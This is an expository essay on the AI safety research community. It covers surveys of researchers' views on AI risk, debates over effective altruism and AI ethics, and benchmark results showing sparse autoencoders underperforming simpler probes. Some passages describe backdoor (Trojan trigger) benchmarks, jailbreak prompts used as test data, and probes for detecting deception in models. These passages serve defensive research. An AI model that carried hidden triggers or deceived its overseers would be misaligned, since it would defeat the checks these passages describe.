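Interpretability's share of safety papers fell as the community grew. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that the community pushed the whole field towards interpretability, but doesn't refute it. After ChatGPT's release, companies needed models that followed instructions and resisted misuse, and much of the growth in safety papers was in research on these problems. The community may have increased the number of interpretability papers while commercial demand increased the number of other safety papers even more. By 2024 MATS was also deliberately reducing interpretability's share of its programme, so the community may have caused some of the latest fall. But most of the fall seems to have come earlier, and a programme with 60 to 80 places could hardly have caused it.

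The number of papers may also have risen for other reasons. Interpretability research is relatively easy to publish, and it is useful to companies, which want to know why their products fail. Either reason would attract people who had never heard of effective altruism.

Comparing three groups of authors could separate these explanations: those with a fellowship or grant from the community, those at AI companies without such ties, and academics with neither. If all three moved into interpretability at the same time and to a similar extent, ease of publication would be the most likely cause. If the company researchers moved first, usefulness to companies would look more important. The community's influence would be clearest if the first group moved well before the others, especially if they chose interpretability over topics that were just as easy to publish.

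Much of the data for this exists or soon will. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, including over 200 from MATS. Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants. But the groups overlap, since many company researchers came through fellowships. Also, an academic who took up interpretability because Nanda's guide made it easy would seem to support the ease-of-publication explanation, even though the community produced the guide.

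Fellowship admissions would allow a cleaner test of whether training changes which problems people work on. MATS could compare what applicants who only just won a place in an interpretability stream were working on two years later with what those who only just missed one were doing. The two groups should have had similar abilities and interests when they applied. If the rejected applicants were just as likely to be doing interpretability, MATS had mainly selected people who would have done it anyway. MATS could also follow applicants who wanted to do interpretability after it cut the number of interpretability places. If some switched to control or evaluations and stayed there, that would be good evidence that a training programme can change people's choice of problem, and not just who gets help.

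## Credibility with mainstream machine learning

Mainstream researchers can accept the alignment community's view of AI risk without accepting its people or its technical results. A computer science professor might believe that AI could kill everyone and distrust effective altruists, but still build on their research. Another might think the fear absurd and gladly hire someone who trained at MATS. Evidence about researchers' views of the risk comes from repeated surveys, evidence about the people mostly from interviews, and evidence about the results from citations, workshops and joint papers.

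### How worried researchers are

Katja Grace, who works at a small research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

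In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey. They wrote to people who had posted AI papers in an online archive and asked what one thing worried them most.

| Year | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 5% |
| 2019 | 524 conference authors | 20% | The same | Median 2% |
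| 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | The same | Median 5% |
| 2022 | 327 computational linguists | 5% | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| 2023 | 2,778 conference authors | 15% | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 5% |
| 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4–8%, depending on the definition | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

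In Grace's surveys the median stayed at 5%, but support for AI safety research grew. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give it a higher priority, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the increase is too big to be chance.

Grace and her colleagues also described to respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Someone with these views agrees with the community about the danger but has no particular reason to switch to working on it.

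The 5% figure is a rough impression. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the chance that this will happen because people cannot control AI, and the median was 10%, even though the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

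### Whether the surveys are biased

The best-known evidence that mainstream researchers share the community's worry is Grace's survey, which came from the community itself and had some funding from Open Philanthropy. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to answer it. After the 2023 survey, headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* challenged that finding.

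Grace answers such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and paying respondents should have attracted people with no strong feelings about the subject. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the mention of extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

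Her best evidence is that people who had thought about this subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, so the result can't be due to enthusiasts for AI safety. But people who have barely considered a question may be especially sensitive to how it is asked. This is the main complaint of O'Donovan and colleagues, who think Grace treated researchers as forecasters and hid how uncertain and varied their opinions were.

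O'Donovan and colleagues let respondents answer in their own words and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Since only 3.4% named existential risk, they conclude that its prominence in public debate doesn't reflect what researchers think. In response to a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

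These results are compatible with Grace's, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about fake news. The categories also split up the community's concerns, which makes them look rarer than they were. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0% about people losing power to AI. Adding existential risk brings the total to at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation, though it may be a little lower because one answer could go into several categories.

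O'Donovan and colleagues also analysed answers from just 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey. They did not pay respondents. They were careful to ask an open question, while Grace took more care over who answered. Neither survey can show exactly how worried the average researcher is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments made people more concerned, or because those already concerned were more likely to seek them out.

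More recent evidence suggests that concern has grown. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the change precisely, since someone might want to slow the most advanced systems and speed up everything else.

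Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that some well-known scientists had also publicly supported a statement by Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's papers ten years earlier. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda as putting the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Christiano and Nanda have long worked on alignment, so their views are little evidence of mainstream opinion. The other scientists' support is better evidence, though famous people who sign or endorse warnings aren't a random sample either.

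### What researchers think of the people

Respondents who took the risk seriously did not necessarily trust others who did. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The question did not mention the AI safety community, and many respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

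Interviews better explain why researchers kept their distance. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines how effective altruists claim expertise in tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. A computer science professor called AI safety a "fringe" topic and said that "maybe if I were a better person" he would spend more time on it. But he expected that he would then lose his funding and support fewer students. He seems to have accepted the moral argument but stayed away for professional reasons.

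One graduate student had rejected effective altruists' arguments about AI because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy about the value of future people. Population ethics may be a good reason to choose a problem, but it would not persuade a colleague whose objection was technical.

Effective altruists also changed their minds about whose opinion should count. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, decided not to recommend a grant to MIRI. He knew little about AI research, so he looked to people who should know more, and few of them endorsed MIRI. By 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy, he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Nick Bostrom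 and MIRI's staff.

He had a point, because hardly any academics had studied the question. But someone who decides that there are no outside experts has less reason to listen when outsiders disagree. In global health, effective altruists could draw on outside expertise. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations, had relied on published cost-effectiveness figures for deworming. It revised its estimate in 2012 after Cochrane, a British charity that reviews medical evidence, identified serious errors in those figures. AI safety had no independent body with comparable evidence.

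Some members saw this weakness themselves. One told Taillandier and colleagues that the main advocates for the movement's causes were all self-taught and that critics were right to point this out, although he thought members had largely made up for it. Most of the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, when a career in AI safety was much harder to explain to a head of department.

### The argument about eugenics

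A harsher criticism concerns the origins of the community's ideas. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the effort to build human-level AI descends from eugenics. Their acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

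Gebru and Torres think that transhumanists kept the eugenicists' aim of creating superior beings but relied on new technology instead of control over who had children. In their account, people with these ideas then helped to found and fund both the leading AI companies and AI safety. They say the resulting project concentrates power and harms marginalised people, while its supporters claim it benefits everyone. They prefer AI systems with a narrow, defined purpose, which engineers can test properly.

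There is good evidence for the link with transhumanism. Taillandier and colleagues describe MIRI as a transhumanist organisation, and a researcher at Bostrom's institute told them that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The rest of the argument is more doubtful. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, responded to an earlier version in a 2023 essay, objecting that the acronym merges movements with very different politics, including some on the left. The interviews partly support this objection. Effective altruists disagreed about whether to put AI ahead of global poverty, and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire the movement, had reservations about doing so.

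The field's origins also can't establish whether AI is dangerous or whether a method for studying it works. Human genetics has roots in eugenics too, as the history of Pearson's journal shows. The criticism would be more serious if researchers had inherited a specific mistake, such as the belief that a single scale can rank all minds by intelligence. Some arguments about superintelligence may depend on a belief like this, and critics can check whether they do, but the experiments on induction heads don't depend on one.

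### AI ethics, a neighbouring community

Gebru is a leading figure in AI ethics, another values-driven community. Its members mainly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and want fairer treatment for the people affected. Many accuse AI safety researchers of diverting money and attention from these harms to speculative ones. Some engineers find it hard to translate calls for justice into changes to a system.

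In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each by whether it matched safety keywords, ethics keywords or both. They then classified the researchers by their papers and studied the 4,564 who had at least two.

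In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. A chain of at most five coauthorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

The 83.1% probably overstates the divide. Co-authors all get credit for a paper's keywords, so the method tends to put them in the same group, and it must do so if they wrote all their papers together. Comparing the result with shuffled labels can't correct for this, because shuffling removes the effect from the baseline. About half of the authors had published work with both kinds of keyword, and the result depends on how one counts them. The 83.1% is higher than the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), so it can't be their average.

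Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the two fields depend on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore doesn't come from the divide between safety and ethics, and probably arises because a few people in any field write a great many papers.

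The groups differ in what they count as good evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less and collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through a conference that tries to bring the two sides together, so the divide may be bigger in the field as a whole.

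Bo and colleagues also give an example of a mistake that both communities could make. Researchers in explainable AI developed ways to show users why a system had made a decision, assuming this would help people work with it. Later experiments found that explanations could make people trust the system too much and make worse decisions. Transparency is one of AI ethics' central values, but that did not guarantee that the explanations would help, so someone had to test them on users.

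Roytburg and Miller collected 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, and most of the twelve conferences are general ones that the community does not control. Reviewers there were clearly willing to accept safety research, at least under Roytburg and Miller's broad definition. Neither study surveyed mainstream researchers' opinions of AI safety.

### The two interpretability communities

Interpretability researchers were also divided among themselves. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both study language models, describe four ways researchers use the word "mechanistic". In the strictest sense, a mechanistic study makes a claim about what causes a model's behaviour. In a looser sense, it is any study of a model's internals. The other two meanings are cultural. "Mechanistic interpretability" can refer to a particular group of people, many of whom came to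 the subject through AI alignment, or to the whole field of interpretability.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a split between two communities. Researchers in language processing were already using probes and similar methods, and they have held an annual workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The alignment-linked group developed alongside them around the work of Chris Olah and his colleagues. Many researchers in the older community eventually accepted the new name for their own work.

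This history makes credibility hard to judge. The Anthropic team's early work on transformers made little use of the older literature on probes. An academic who had contributed to that literature could accept the team's results and still resent the attention they received. If she later called her own work "mechanistic", she might have adopted the newcomers' methods or only their vocabulary.

Citations offer some evidence of what other researchers found useful. Marius Mosbach and colleagues studied papers from two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023 and surveyed 138 people in the field for *From Insights to Actions* (2024). They found that researchers outside interpretability often cited its papers and considered the work important. But the most influential papers outside interpretability tended to mention its findings without depending on them. Orgad, Barez and colleagues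 summarise the study more bluntly in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), saying that in most citations, researchers don't credit the work with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model.

A paper can help people decide what to try without changing their procedures. Mosbach's study is also mostly about the older community, because much of the alignment-linked work appeared on company websites and forums, and some of the best-known results came out near the end of the study period or after it. The study therefore shows that mainstream researchers respected interpretability, but it provides much less evidence about whether they respected the newcomers' part of it.

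Conference workshops are a more direct sign of credibility. The ICML conference hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024 and another on "actionable" interpretability in 2025. Enthusiasts organise workshops, which usually accept unfinished work, but a conference has limited space and has to choose among proposals. Even so, for 21.8% of the papers submitted to the 2025 workshop, at least one reviewer complained that the findings had too little practical use.

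### Forums and peer review

The newcomers' habit of publishing outside journals and conferences had advantages. A forum post can appear on the day its author finishes it and receive detailed comments within hours, whereas conference review takes months. The author can report a failed experiment or a half-formed idea that reviewers would probably reject. Readers can also follow the debate, as they did when Wei Dai and later Daniel Filan questioned Olah's programme. Filan's review appeared about a year after the original post, while few conference reviewers return to a paper to check whether its promises were met.

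The main loss was that nobody had to satisfy an independent critic before publishing. Conference authors can't choose their reviewers, who may ask for a missing comparison or point out that someone has already done the work. The outside groups that repeated experiments from *Toy Models of Superposition* did more than most reviewers, but the Anthropic team had chosen whom to ask.

Forum readers are also likely to share an author's basic assumptions. They may argue at length about whether an experiment detects deception without asking whether the approach is worthwhile. A sceptical academic might ask this at once, but she has little reason to read the forum, so she is unlikely to see the result or give the author her criticism.

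Peer review doesn't reliably solve these problems. Orgad and colleagues say that reviewers accept interpretability papers for having a new method, without requiring any evidence that it is useful, and that many papers lack a rigorous comparison with other approaches. Someone could test whether forums or conferences catch more errors by trying to reproduce similar results from each and counting the failures. Until then, it seems sensible to post early and submit to a conference later, as many researchers already do.

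### Moving away from effective altruism

Some people in AI safety have tried to protect their reputations by dropping the name of effective altruism, the movement that recruited them. The association became awkward after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, collapsed. 80,000 Hours has since made AI its main focus. Some local and university effective altruism groups have taken neutral names or become AI safety groups, and people who once called themselves effective altruists now often say only that they work on AI safety. It is unclear how common this is, because most of the evidence is anecdotal and comes from members who dislike the change.

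Some of these people may have changed their beliefs. Others still hold them but think the label puts off colleagues, donors or officials. Outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart. A neutral name may encourage reviewers to judge the work on its merits, but it also makes shared assumptions and funders harder to see. Critics need to know about these to notice when a whole group might be wrong for the same reason.

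The change could also make the community less uniform. Newcomers who care about privacy or product reliability may challenge ideas that effective altruists take for granted. Some effective altruists worry instead that organisations will recruit so widely and speak so cautiously that they forget about the risk of extinction. Leaders in the field still differ greatly from the average researcher on this risk. In February 2026, several dozen of them gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100.

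### Whether interpretability was a bridge

Interpretability did bring people from the two sides together. Orgad's co-authors include Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach, along with researchers at Oxford, the Technion and Google DeepMind. They present alignment as one of five areas where interpretability has most to offer, and argue that without interpretability nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned. Olah and Nanda had made a similar case to people worried about AI risk, but this paper was written largely by academics.

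Interpretability can appeal to mainstream researchers because there are many reasons to want to understand AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 3.8% of answers were about AI being a "black box", slightly more than were about existential risk. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. A researcher who agrees has a reason to study interpretability even if she thinks talk of extinction is silly.

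For the same reason, working on interpretability need not change anyone's opinion of the risk. Most of the increase in support for safety research came between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released and while mechanistic interpretability was still a small field that few conference authors would have known well. Rapid progress in AI is a more likely cause, and papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have helped by describing the dangers in familiar terms. This is only a guess from the timing, because the surveys did not ask respondents why they had changed their minds.

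Wider acceptance also drew attention from people with no stake in the work's success. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to show that an interpretability method does better than standard ones, such as further training or giving the model different instructions. The community had seldom had to show this, because it valued understanding for its own sake.

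## Critics and negative results, 2023–2025

From late 2023 to early 2025, mechanistic interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They hoped SAEs would deal with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Critics had been asking since early 2023 whether interpretability tools could do anything better than simpler methods. In early 2025 several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods, which usually performed better.

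### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite such lists as sums of a few recurring patterns:

1. The encoder takes the activation vector *x* and estimates how strongly each of a large number of features is present. It computes *z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so most features are off.
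2. The decoder has a direction for each feature, which is a list as long as *x*. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*.
3. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed numbers. The rest is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and let between 80 and 320 of them be active at a time.

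*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to decades of work on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to explain how the brain represents images. SAEs appealed to alignment researchers because they didn't have to decide in advance what to look for. A linear probe can only detect a property that someone has thought of and collected examples of. With an SAE, researchers can work out what each feature means afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it, usually with a language model's help.

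However, the penalty can remove important information. Suppose a text is strongly about chess (2) and faintly French (0.2), the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and λ is 0.5. Keeping the French feature adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the loss. Dropping it adds only 0.2² = 0.04, so training drops it. The penalty can also distort features. A feature for words that start with S may stay off for "short" if the SAE has a separate feature for that word, because one active feature adds less to the penalty than two. Researchers call this feature absorption. By January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues had compiled a list of problems with SAEs.

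### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In the autumn of 2023, two teams showed that SAEs could find readable features in language models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) in September. The alignment community helped produce the paper. MATS supported Cunningham, and two co-authors had funding from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism.

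The better-known result, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), came from Chris Olah's team at Anthropic on 4 October. "Monosemantic" means having only one meaning. The team used an SAE to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

It was not obvious that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a large model. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model said it was the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature affected the model's answers rather than only becoming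 active when the topic came up. They also found features related to deception and flattery, but warned that an honest model could have such features too.

Many people hoped SAEs would eventually list all of a model's features, which would allow the safety checks that superposition had seemed to rule out. The two Anthropic papers showed that many features made sense to people, but not that the lists were complete. They also showed that some features could change what a model said, for example by making it talk about a bridge, but a user can also do that with a prompt.

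### Early criticism

Calls for such comparisons came before the SAE papers. On 9 February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, began a series of 12 posts, *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*. He pointed out that almost every plan for making AI safe included interpretability, but that engineers hardly used its tools on real problems. He thought researchers who aimed to align powerful AI systems should judge a tool by whether it helped with a practical task.

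Casper had also worked on such a task, which he discussed on AXRP that May. A researcher plants a Trojan horse in a network, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave when the input contains a certain trigger, and then checks whether interpretability tools help people find it. The task resembles the auditing game that Olah's team had played at OpenAI, but a benchmark lets other people repeat the test and compare tools.

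One answer to Casper is that basic science often takes a long time to become useful. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, makes a version of this argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says that someone who would rather keep improving models should still hope that others are trying to understand them. This resembles Kitcher's case for dividing researchers among approaches, and it leaves open how many should work on interpretability.

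Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a broader attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). He went through Neel Nanda's list of ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them. He mainly argued that each goal probably had a more direct route. For example, he thought someone who wants to predict what future systems will do should work on prediction, because interpretability had mostly explained behaviour that was already known. He also thought that auditing a model for deception was out of reach, that conceptual work was more urgent, and that successful interpretability could help companies build more powerful AI.

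Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed, replying that this was the wrong way to reason about new science because breakthroughs open up possibilities that people could not have imagined beforehand. That is true, but it defends MIRI's mathematics or any other basic research equally well, so it can't show that interpretability deserves more people than the alternatives. A month later Segerie debated Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, and began with his claim about deception. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* objects that Segerie had a very hard task, because he had to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible futures.

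Nobody could settle that dispute in 2023, because it was about research that did not yet exist. Casper's complaint was easier to check, since someone only had to run an interpretability tool and a simpler method on the same task and see which did better.

### Steering a model

Wu, Arora and colleagues did this for 500 concepts in *AxBench*, published in January 2025. Most of the team, including Potts, was at Stanford. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released in 2024.

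In the steering test, each method was used to make a model work a concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe. Another language model gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, 3 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero.

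The detection test measured how well each method recognised texts that contained the concept. It used AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
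| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, using the feature's existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, choosing the feature with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods of this kind, averages the model's activity over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat SAEs on both tests. SAEs steered better than linear probes, but prompting steered far better than either.

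The SAEs scored poorly at detection mostly because their features were badly labeled. When Wu and colleagues chose features using examples instead of labels, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later showed that choosing features differently could improve steering a lot. They matched features to the topic tags on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With many of these features, SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although still less well than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only their best matches, while AxBench set the concepts in advance. Their result therefore shows that SAEs contain some good features for steering, but a user may not find one for the concept she needs.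 They also think prompting is a somewhat unfair standard because developers train these models to follow instructions, though it is still the standard that matters to someone who wants to control a model.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on a task closer to safety, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Several of them had built Gemma Scope. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with problems as hard as deception.

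They trained probes on the activity of Gemma 2 9B as it processed 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text that tricks a model into answering. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They tested the probes on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

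An ordinary linear probe did better than SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the reverse, because a linear probe can draw on all of the model's activity at a layer, while an SAE probe uses only a few features and so should ignore accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts similar to the training data and at least 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe was almost perfect on similar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

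Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give a probe that works better on new data, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. He saw the result as evidence against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's representation of harm, which could differ slightly from the definition in the researchers' labels. On that view, a better test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

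These objections are reasonable, and Smith and colleagues had already said they were unsure how even an ideal SAE should perform. But an SAE that misses harmful intent is of limited use to someone who needs to detect it, whatever the reason. A member of the team replied to Marks that the result was only one of several that had changed the team's mind. Other attempts to find a use for SAEs had also failed, and if SAEs were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

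In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni and Engels tested SAE probes in situations where they ought to help, such as when there were few examples, many wrong labels or new kinds of data. SAE probes sometimes beat standard methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Apollo Research also found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. An Anthropic team found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, but Kantamneni and Engels found that a stronger kind of ordinary probe could usually match this sort of gain.

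### Why low reconstruction error hid the problem

Until then, researchers had mostly improved SAEs by reducing reconstruction error while keeping few features active. An SAE can do very well on both measures and still lose what a safety researcher needs.

Suppose a model represents each prompt with two numbers. The first is 10 for the half of prompts that contain dangerous words and 0 for the rest. The second is 1 if the user intends harm and 0 otherwise. For 98% of familiar prompts, both numbers are zero or both are nonzero. The other 2% are misleading, like the request to count the words in a dangerous question.

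An SAE with one feature, for dangerous words, can reproduce the first number exactly and predict the second from it. Its prediction for harmful intent is 0.98 when the words are present and 0.02 when they are absent. The total variance of the two numbers is 25.25, and the average squared error is 0.0196. The SAE therefore explains 99.9% of the variance, which most researchers would call an excellent reconstruction.

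A probe on the original numbers can detect the user's intent directly and is always right. A probe on the reconstruction can use only the dangerous words. It is right for 98% of the familiar prompts, but would be right for only 50% of a new collection in which half the prompts were misleading.

Smith and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Gemma. They trained one linear probe to detect harmful prompts from the model's original activity and another to detect them from the SAE's reconstruction of that activity. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Given 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt, the first probe would rank at most one pair wrongly and the second nearly 50.

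Korznikov and colleagues later found a similar problem using artificial data. They combined 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE reconstructed the data equally well, each explaining about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43%. Real networks may not consist of separate features in this way, but SAEs should at least work on data that fits the theory behind them.

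### Features in an untrained network

Researchers had also relied on whether people or other AI models could make sense of an SAE's features. That kind of evidence needs a control, as neuroscientists showed in 2009. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs, and found apparent brain activity when they did not correct for the large number of places they had checked.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol ran a similar experiment with SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies that had learned nothing because their weights had been replaced with random numbers. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers measured how well a language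 model could use the description to predict where the feature was active.

For many of the models, features from copies with random weights scored about as well as features from the trained versions. Scores fell to chance only when the researchers fed the model random noise in place of each word. A random network can still respond to "dog" differently from "cat", so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a feature for "dog" that is easy to describe but doesn't reflect anything the network has learned.

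Anthropic ran this check on its one-layer transformer in 2023, and the scores distinguished the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues found a clear gap for their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models got bigger. Toxicologists had made the same kind of mistake with the Ames test's 90% figure.

The Bristol team did not conclude that SAEs find nothing real. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few words. The usual score did not capture this difference.

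Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse, with a trained model and partly random SAEs. SAEs whose features had to stay close to random starting directions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. But each feature could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn. When they fixed the directions completely, the SAEs did much worse at reconstruction and at editing facts in the model. The interpretability scores were therefore too generous but still somewhat informative.

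### Who ran the tests, and how long it took

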